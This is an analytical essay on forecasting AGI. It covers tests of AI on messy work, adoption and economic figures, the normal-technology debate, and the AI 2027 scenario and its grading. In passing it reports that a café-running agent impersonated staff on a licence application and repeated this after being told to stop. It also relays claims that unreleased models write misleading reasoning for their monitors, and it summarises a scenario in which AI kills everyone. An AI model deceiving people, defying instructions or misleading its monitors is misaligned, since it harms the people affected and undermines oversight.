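A clean task has a clear goal, all the necessary information and an answer that someone can check. In a messy task, the goal is vague, some of the context is missing, other people are involved, and feedback is slow or ambiguous. Running a company is messy, for example, partly because its head has to decide which problems deserve attention.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task, a reliable score for each, and at least some successes to reinforce. A developer can run a programming task a thousand times in an afternoon and have software score every attempt. But running a café for two months produces a single profit figure, which may depend more on the weather or the rent than on any decision the manager made.

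Developers can get around this by having people or other models rate the work, or by building simulated businesses. But ratings reward work that looks good at the time, and a simulation rewards whatever succeeds under its rules. AI companies also have commercial reasons to focus on code, since programmers are expensive and better coding helps the companies improve their own models.

One of the four big uncertainties Wiblin lists is spillover, meaning how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If spillover is strong, scaling up current training methods might be enough to reach human level at messy work too. If it is weak, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at management. AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but Wiblin had seen nothing published that settles the question.

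### Results on messy work

The tests below are ordered roughly from the cleanest work to the messiest. All results except the Remote Labor Index score are those Wiblin reported in July 2026.

| Test | What the AI does | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Work by people in those professions | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
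| Remote Labor Index | Complete projects from freelance marketplaces | The work that a paid freelancer delivered | Best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work with thousands of disordered files | Not given | Fable 5 met every requirement about 3% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Over $60,000, by the creators' estimate | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier |
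| AI Village | Real projects such as fundraising and organising events | Not given | $2,000 for charity and an event that drew 23 people, among other things |
| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | Manages a real café with two human baristas | Other cafés, most of which fail within a few years | Cash fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco | Manages a real shop | Other shops | Cash fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

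AI has improved fastest on GDPval. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. AI models have since replaced people as graders, so part of the rise in scores may come from that change. But less than a year before Wiblin wrote, AI graders still preferred the human answers, which suggests most of the improvement is real.

Fable 5 did extremely well on GDPval and very badly on AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase's scoring helps explain the gap, because a task counts as passed only if the model meets every requirement. If a task had 30 independent requirements and the model met each one 89% of the time, it would meet all 30 only 3% of the time. Without scores from people on the same tasks, nobody can tell how far 3% is from a competent employee's result.

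Vending-Bench 2 is also hard to interpret. The best strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their goods for almost nothing and then stock only high-margin items, but models fail to work this out. Some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so the score reflects both business skill and willingness to be ruthless.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, provides the most realistic evidence. Mona, an agent that runs a café, hired the baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually placed food orders on time. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Luna, an agent that runs a shop, is fairly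 good at daily operations but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

Mona made most of these mistakes despite having the relevant information. A model that can pass a catering exam can state that eggs need cooking, but Mona did not use that information when it placed the order. The losses are weaker evidence, because rents in San Francisco are very high, many human owners lose money in their first months, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison.

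All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The more recent trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work included both, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The trial covers only one small research organisation, but it suggests that the gap had not closed by late 2026.

### Tasks and whole jobs

In its original time-horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. An automatic test checks only what its author thought to include, while a person who has to use the work also notices whether it fits with everything else and whether others could maintain it.

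A job is also more than a collection of tasks. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In a long task, each step depends on what earlier steps revealed, as when fixing one fault in a complex system exposes the next. GDPval removes most of this dependence, because someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files, and nobody has to deal with the consequences of the result later.

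AI could therefore beat professionals on nearly every task in a list and still be unable to replace any of those professionals. Such a system would meet a definition of AGI built from short, separate tasks, like the O*NET question, but not one based on whole jobs. Someone who thinks AI will need many more years to handle messy work should give very different dates for the two definitions.

### How to measure whether the gap is closing

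AI is improving at both clean and messy work. Wiblin describes the change in messy work as "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". No existing test can show which is improving faster, because a coding benchmark score and a café's bank balance have no common unit.

A test organisation could measure assignments by the human working time they require. It could collect real assignments from many employers, ranging from an hour to a month of work, and prepare two versions of each that call for the same final product. In the clean version, the AI would get a precise brief and only the relevant files. In the messy version, it would get the original vague request, the whole disordered archive, and colleagues who give information only when asked and sometimes change their minds.

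Professionals would complete both versions to measure how long each takes a person. Experienced reviewers would then accept or reject each piece of work without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it. The organisation would keep the assignments secret and test several generations of models on them, including old ones.

The results would give each model two 50% time horizons, *h*₁ for the clean versions and *h*₂ for the messy ones. The gap in doublings is

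*g* = log₂(*h*₁/*h*₂).

If *g* falls from one generation to the next, the gap is closing. Because the professionals' times already include the extra hours people need for messy tasks, *g* measures only the extra difficulty for AI.

How fast the horizon on messy work grows could change a forecast by years. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours on clean work and one hour on messy work, a gap *g* of 4 doublings, and the clean horizon doubles every 131 days. The messy horizon must double 7.4 times to reach a month of work, or 167 hours. That would take about 2.6 years if it also doubles every 131 days, 1.8 years if it doubles every 90 days, and 5.3 years if it doubles every 262 days.

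Andon Labs' experiments could provide a second check if somebody paired each AI-run shop with a human-managed one that had the same starting money and similar premises. This would take dozens of pairs, because luck greatly affects any single shop's profits.

### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

The observations below would help show which side is right. Further famous proofs by AI would no longer help, because Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect AI to do well where answers are easy to check.

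| What to observe | If current methods are enough | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clean and messy work | Stays the same or shrinks | Widens as clean horizons keep growing |
| Unfamiliar problems | Models from training runs of $10 billion or more do clearly better on problems unlike their training data | Scores on such problems level off while ordinary benchmark scores rise |
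| Experience in a job | An agent with six months of notes clearly outperforms a new copy of itself | The notes help little, and people have to correct the same mistakes again |
| AI-run businesses | Some do as well as matched businesses with human managers | Most do worse or need people to rescue them |
| New ideas | Models choose research questions that specialists then take up | Models mainly solve problems that people have chosen |

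The row on unfamiliar problems follows a proposal by Sarma and colleagues, who point out that both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. The test problems would have to be of a new kind, because a model can answer a reworded old problem from memory. How to design such problems remains unsolved.

Both sides could also claim to be right if a developer solves the problem with a modest change, such as letting a model update its own weights as it works. LeCun's supporters could call that the missing piece, while their opponents could call it another improvement to neural networks. Forecasters should decide in advance which changes would count as a new method. The date of AGI depends more on how long the change takes to find than on what it is called, and both sides would consider two years a short delay.

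## Judging what today's adoption of AI says about AGI

Figures on AI adoption are easier to get than careful tests of AI on messy work, but they are weak evidence of how close AGI is. This is true both of the billion users and huge spending on data centres, which some people take as signs that AGI is close, and of ordinary productivity growth, which others take as a sign that it is far away. The spread of a technology depends on prices, laws and how quickly organisations change, as well as on what the technology can do, so most adoption figures would look much the same whether AGI were three years away or thirty. Adoption does affect later capability, mainly by attracting money for chips.

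### Why adoption and capability come apart

Businesses would keep finding uses for existing AI models for years even if every developer stopped training new ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that today's models could transform the economy, but that people would first have to make them reliable, connect them to existing systems, supply unwritten professional knowledge, and change regulations. He expects this to take a couple of decades. He agrees with people who say that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could eventually bring about this transformation.

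Adoption could therefore grow quickly even if AI stopped improving. Todd's comparison of forecasts put the share of work tasks done with AI help at 5.7% at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every two years, it would pass 45% by the end of 2031, but this growth alone wouldn't show whether models had improved.

AI capability can also be far ahead of adoption. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading chain of thought for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future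 leading models for internal use, and some think training should stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The anonymous accounts are impressions rather than measurements, and company culture may colour them. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not materialise when expected. Public evidence does support the claim about capability, since unreleased models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of results in October. Those results show a lead in mathematics, but nobody outside the companies knows how far it extends to ordinary office work.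 Lorica notes that even METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Mills reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

If companies keep their best models internal, adoption figures will measure the use of weaker ones, and AGI could exist without affecting those figures. A forecaster who expects companies to do this should predict a later date for when anyone can buy AGI, without changing the date for when it first exists.

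### What the adoption figures count

US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Much of the confusion about adoption comes from mixing measures of different things.

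| Measure | What it counts | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use AI at all | More than a billion (late 2026) | How often they use it, and for what |
| AI-assisted work | Share of work tasks done with AI help | 5.7% (end of 2025) | Whether the help saved any time |
| Business adoption | Firms that use AI | Growing rapidly, though most use it little or not at all (mid-2026) | How much of each firm's work involves AI |
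| Company revenue | What OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in over a year at the current rate | $100 billion (July 2026) | What customers gained from their purchases |

AI adoption looks fastest when measured by number of users. About 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of early computers. They write that, depending on the measure, people may have adopted generative AI much more slowly than the PC.

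Useful AI can have little effect on national output while it assists so little work. If AI saves a quarter of the time on the 5.7% of tasks it helps with, it frees about 1.4% of all working time. Over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that would add less than half a percentage point a year to output growth, even if people used all the saved time to produce more.

Averages also hide a few organisations that use AI very intensively. Lambert observes that the leading AI companies, in particular OpenAI and Anthropic, are the ones running thousands of agents at once to improve their own work. They employ a tiny share of the workforce, so their use barely changes national figures, even though it affects future models most directly.

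### Effects on output and jobs

The clearest economic effect of AI so far comes from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the construction boom. The boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. The boom and the accompanying rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

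These are effects of spending. Construction workers and shareholders would have had the same money to spend even if the new data centres had never run a useful program, so the estimate is not evidence of what AI can do. Furman left out productivity gains. He thinks they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Official figures are consistent with his view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth had picked up earlier, but Carollo and colleagues attribute that mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

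Studies of young workers have looked for earlier signs, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. Their results differ:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) shows that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
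- In Canada, a Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising quickly, and higher rates also reduce hiring. Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones removes part of the effect of rates, but the exposed jobs include many in technology, which may be more sensitive to rates than most. The Stanford gap is large enough to take seriously. Even if AI caused all of it, the most likely explanation would be that AI can do many of the tasks firms used to give beginners, which is far less than matching professionals across most intellectual work.

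Employment can also rise as AI improves, because people often want more of something when it becomes cheaper. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Narayanan gives translation as a more extreme case. AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Anyone judging machine translation by translators' jobs would have badly underestimated its quality.

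Company announcements can mislead in the opposite direction. Narayanan and his colleagues examined cases in which employers blamed AI for layoffs of software engineers. In every case, the company was under financial pressure, and AI was a convenient explanation.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed argument that people should expect slow effects. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will affect society through the same gradual process as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal. They do not mean that its effects will be minor. In this process, someone invents a method, companies build products from it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits then change to make good use of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan illustrates the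 first three steps with language models, AI code editors, and people making simple apps for themselves.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed them gained little until they redesigned the whole building around a production line. They then had to learn by trial and error how to change the way they organised, hired and trained workers. Steam followed a similar course. An essay published by the IMF (2025) describes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

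The essay gives another reason for delay, specific to AI. A program such as AlphaZero can master chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a bad mistake can kill somebody, so developers could expand their trials only gradually. The process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm.

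Narayanan's 2026 version puts more weight on reliability. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can delegate those tasks to it, but if it fails at random 30% of the time, the employer has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling work where mistakes have serious consequences.

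He has also become more open to an exception. In 2025 he and Kapoor rejected very fast takeoff scenarios and thought AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually. In July 2026 he said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, breaks the pattern. He thinks companies could achieve such self-improvement in the lab, but denies that AGI or superintelligence would automatically follow. New medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

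Narayanan said in that talk that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries. That judgement soon looked dated, because within five months AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His argument about adoption does not depend on it. He is mainly forecasting when AI will transform society, and he could be right even if a company builds AGI in 2028.

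The essay contains one argument against forecasting AGI itself. As machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work, so the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing and AI may never complete it. This is a good objection to OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work" without a date. A forecaster can avoid the problem by fixing the list in advance, as the O*NET question does by comparing AI with professionals in 2025.

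### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and capable AI might help deploy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the first point by distinguishing availability from use. A new model can be available to offices worldwide on the day of its release, but the people there still have to change how they work and learn which of its answers to trust.

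Coding shows how much delay remains even under favourable conditions. Programmers work on computers, can test most results immediately, and have adopted agents faster than almost anyone else. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. In his account, coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, including testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive.

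Healthcare has the same problem and several others. Errors can injure patients, privacy rules restrict the data that hospitals can share, and regulations sometimes forbid uses of AI that would work. The Mayo Clinic has hundreds of AI models and still needs its specialists. A single diffusion lag for "AI" is therefore of little use, and a forecast of social effects should give separate dates for industries with different rules and consequences of error.

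The idea that AI could deploy itself is a stronger reply, but it applies mostly to future systems. A sufficiently capable agent could read a company's files, interview its staff, connect its databases and write new procedures. The need for this kind of work is much of the reason earlier technologies were slow to produce benefits. But the agent could not shorten a clinical trial to a week or give itself legal permission to practise medicine. Suppose deployment in some industry would normally take 20 years, half spent on integration and half on waiting for evidence, approval and trust. If AI did the integration ten times as fast, deployment would still take 11 years. In an industry with little regulation, the waiting might take only two years, so deployment with the same integration work would take three. New firms built around AI could shorten this further by taking customers from older firms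 that are slow to reorganise.

Today's slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread, because current models need people to fit them into an organisation, whereas AGI, by definition, could do most of the intellectual part of that job. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for underestimating how different AI may be from earlier technologies. AI's slow effects so far can't settle that dispute, because both sides could expect them while AI still depends on people to deploy it.

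### Three ways deployment could speed up progress

Adoption might still be on the path to AGI if it helped developers build better models. It could do this by bringing in money, supplying experience that developers cannot produce themselves, or speeding up AI research.

Selling AI pays for part of the computing power that developers need to train the next models, but investors pay for much more. The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined cash flow from operations for the first time. They are making up the difference with leases, joint ventures and various kinds of debt. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year would pay for fewer than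 three one-gigawatt data centre campuses, at the paper's estimate of about $41 billion each, even if the two companies had no other costs.

Revenue matters mostly because it persuades investors that more will follow, so this link depends on their staying confident. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned American data centres will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Nobody can finance that on the promise of AGI alone, so disappointing sales could slow AI progress years before any technical limit did. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a predictive signal because investors have their own money at stake. But investors can make a good return on AI that never gets near AGI, so their spending is better evidence of future computing power than of what that computing power will achieve.

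When a programmer accepts, edits or rejects an AI agent's work, the company that built the agent may learn something about what it did wrong. How much this feedback matters for AGI depends on how AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, inside its own laboratory. In the normal-technology view, each advance needs feedback from products that people use, and those products can spread only as organisations adapt to them.

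Developers can do without most of that feedback from customers if training on mathematics and code carries over to messy work. Otherwise, they may need long records of real projects, including what went wrong months later, in which case slow adoption would delay AGI. Customers may also refuse to share the most useful records, which often contain trade secrets or personal information. The link between adoption and progress is convincing for self-driving cars and plausible for general models, but no public study measures how much customers' use has improved general models, and forecasters should give the link little weight for them until one does.

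**AI tools can speed up AI research**, and this link now has the most direct evidence. In a November assessment, METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Two months earlier, Narayanan had warned against inferring faster progress from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude was leading. He argued that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily automate them, and that even if every task were automated, people would still have to connect them. He added that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Researchers who all use similar models may also end up with similar ideas.

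METR's result partly addresses this, because METR measured improvement in the models instead of counting tasks. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had redacted details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This feedback hardly depends on public adoption. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research whether or not anyone has bought the previous one. Nationwide growth in chatbot use contributes only indirectly, by helping to pay for the researchers' chips. Forecasters studying this feedback should look at how AI companies use AI internally and set aside most of the national statistics.

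### How much each observation should change a forecast

An observation is useful for forecasting AGI only if it is clearly more likely in one kind of future than in another. Suppose that AGI is "near" if it arrives by the end of 2032 and "far" if it arrives later or never. Bayes' rule can then be written in terms of odds, the probability of "near" divided by the probability of "far":

new odds = old odds × P(observation if near) / P(observation if far).

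The probabilities in the next table are illustrative guesses, which readers can replace with their own. The last column shows the updated probability that AGI is near for a forecaster who starts at 30% and then makes only the observation in that row.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | If AGI is near | If AGI is far | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people use chatbots than in 2026 | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 31% |
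| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at least doubles in a year | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Annual US productivity growth stays below 3% | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
| At several ordinary firms, AI does a whole office job for six months without help | 30% | 3% | 10 | 81% |

Rising chatbot use is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, because cheap and useful software will probably gain users whether or not AGI is near. Revenue is somewhat better evidence, since customers are more likely to pay for much larger amounts of work if AI can do it well, but it also grows when more firms discover an existing product. Flat productivity is only slight evidence that AGI is further away, because AI that becomes capable in 2027 would have had little time to change how firms work.

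A whole job done without help is different, because the AI would need to stay reliable for months, remember what it had learned and cope with vague instructions, all abilities that critics say current methods lack. The observation would count only if nobody corrected the work or took over the difficult cases. By that standard, the AI-run café and shop were still far from success in mid-2026. This row is also the most sensitive to the guessed probabilities. If such a job had a 10% chance of appearing even when AGI was far away, the ratio would fall to 3 and the 30% would rise only to 56%.

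Not seeing AI do a whole job would be much weaker evidence. With the probabilities in the table, it would lower the 30% to about 24%. AI might be able to do the job without our seeing it, because employers might be cautious, the law might require a human signature, or the only capable system might still be inside the company that built it.

The ratios also cannot simply be multiplied together, because many of the new chatbot users will be paying customers, so growth in users and growth in revenue are partly the same evidence. Growth that everyone already expected when they made their forecasts is not new evidence either. A single disappointing product should also count for little. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many disappointed people turned to the normal-technology view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written by proponents of that view, did not welcome the shift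 and questioned how reliable people's evidence could have been if a single release changed their minds.

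## Using scenarios without treating them as predictions

A scenario describes one way an event could happen, with the steps in order and a cause for each, while a forecast gives the event's probability. Scenarios help forecasters notice steps that a trend line leaves out, such as a government taking control of AI research. They also let organisations rehearse decisions, as armed forces do when they simulate a war over Taiwan.

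*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, was published in April 2025 and describes month by month how AI might overtake people at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his four co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a scenario that correctly anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team's stated goal for *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", which makes it easy to mistake for a forecast.

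### The causal chain in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research and uses each model to help build the next one.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's programmers | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
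| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research, and most human staff can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 | |

At three times normal speed, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The other half of progress comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so even in June overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

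The scenario also has a political storyline, in which China's government centralises the country's AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027, intensifying the arms race. It then splits into two endings, one where the race continues and AI eventually kills everyone, and another where a slowdown leads to a more hopeful result.

*AI 2027* describes its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. *AI 2027* warns that this stage could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, so the events of 2027 might take ten weeks or five years.

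### Why the story is set in 2027

The authors published separate estimates of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their most likely years were 2027 or 2028. The chance of much later dates pushed their medians to between 2028 and 2030.

Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that they kept the earlier date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is only about a one-in-five chance that progress would be faster.

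Scenarios can also move too fast because writers usually give each stage its most likely length. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each of which will most likely take four months but has a median of six because long delays are possible. Using the most likely lengths, the scenario takes 20 months. The median for all five stages together is more than 30 months, since at least one of them will probably run late.

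### How news reports misread the authors' update

After the group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that it had postponed its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent and others:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
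- Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with the model's output when every setting was at its median.
- Some attributed the date displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's settings.

For example, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the full automation of coding by 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s. The table shows how much the choice of starting point matters. It uses the authors' medians for AGI and treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

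| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Real delay | Apparent delay, measured from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

The newspapers were right about the direction of the change, since both authors had moved their dates later. The group accepted some of the blame for the confusion because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

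The authors' medians have since moved earlier again, but the scenario's dates have stayed the same. The authors' latest probabilities are therefore a better guide to what they currently believe.

### Why detail lowers a scenario's probability

A story comes true only if every step in it does. If the steps are *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on up to *A*ₙ, the probability of the whole story is

P(story) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ if *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ if all the earlier steps happen).

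If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step it would be 60%, and at 60% per step well under 1%. Every extra detail lowers the probability, although it may make the story more vivid and easier to believe.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) that the group tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. One was the exact goal that the AI develops, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding that detail to a story with an 11% probability would lower the story's probability to between 1% and 2%.

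This arithmetic applies only to the exact story, and AGI could arrive in 2027 by many other routes. Coding might be automated on the same date even if China never steals a model or the AI has a different goal. So the fact that *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in full is not a good reason to dismiss early AGI. A detailed story in which AGI takes until 2060 would be just as improbable. To estimate the chance of AGI by a given date, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the routes that lead to it by then, including those nobody has written down.

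*Comments on “AI 2027”* raises a better objection. It accepts that precise stories attract attention and can be proved wrong, but finds no good reason to offer only one story when its authors do not think it very likely. The scenario's two endings do not solve this, because they share the same premises about how fast AI improves. A second version in which AI helped researchers much less would have shown readers which later events depended on that speed.

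### How the authors graded their own scenario

The scenario's detail makes it easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers with what happened and converts each comparison into a pace. If a quantity takes twelve months to reach the level it reaches in nine months in the scenario, its pace is 75%.

The first grading, in February 2026, covered 15 numerical predictions and gave an overall pace of about 65%. Individual results varied widely.

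| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%.

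In August 2026 the same group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from its scoring, and had begun to score AI's help with research separately for public and unreleased models. Some of the apparent improvement may come from these changes, because the disappointing SWE-Bench result no longer counted.

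The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 was much less accurate. AI Futures Project found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into a national project. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then in the scenario, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned public awareness of AI, which had not increased in the survey that AI Futures Project had chosen to measure it.

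### Turning a pace into a date

To get a new date for Automated Coder, the authors stretched the time between the scenario's publication and the event:

new date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace.

Here 2025.25 stands for April 2025 and 2027 for the start of that year. At a pace of 75%, the scenario's 1.75 years become 2.33, so the milestone arrives around the end of July 2027. Paces from 90% down to 70% give dates from March to October 2027, and the 60% that Kokotajlo also considered gives early March 2028. If the milestone instead belongs in March 2027, when Agent-3 takes over coding, a pace of 75% moves it to November.

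The formula assumes that everything slows down equally. But in *AI 2027* the later events happen quickly because AI has already sped up research, so a delay in that speedup should delay them more than the average implies. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the headline pace hid such a delay, since AI's help with research had scored only 17% in the first grading. One of the graders replied that the score was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. That is a fair explanation, but it means the scenario started from a level of AI assistance that its authors no longer think existed.

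Even without that problem, the pace so far may not last. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI's help with research was far behind the other measures in August but ahead of them in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was now accelerating progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. Moving the scenario's Automated Coder five months earlier would put it in August 2026, which had already passed when they made the calculation. This measure and the August average give dates up to 14 months apart, so a forecaster should keep the measures separate and give most weight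 to the one that drives the event being forecast.

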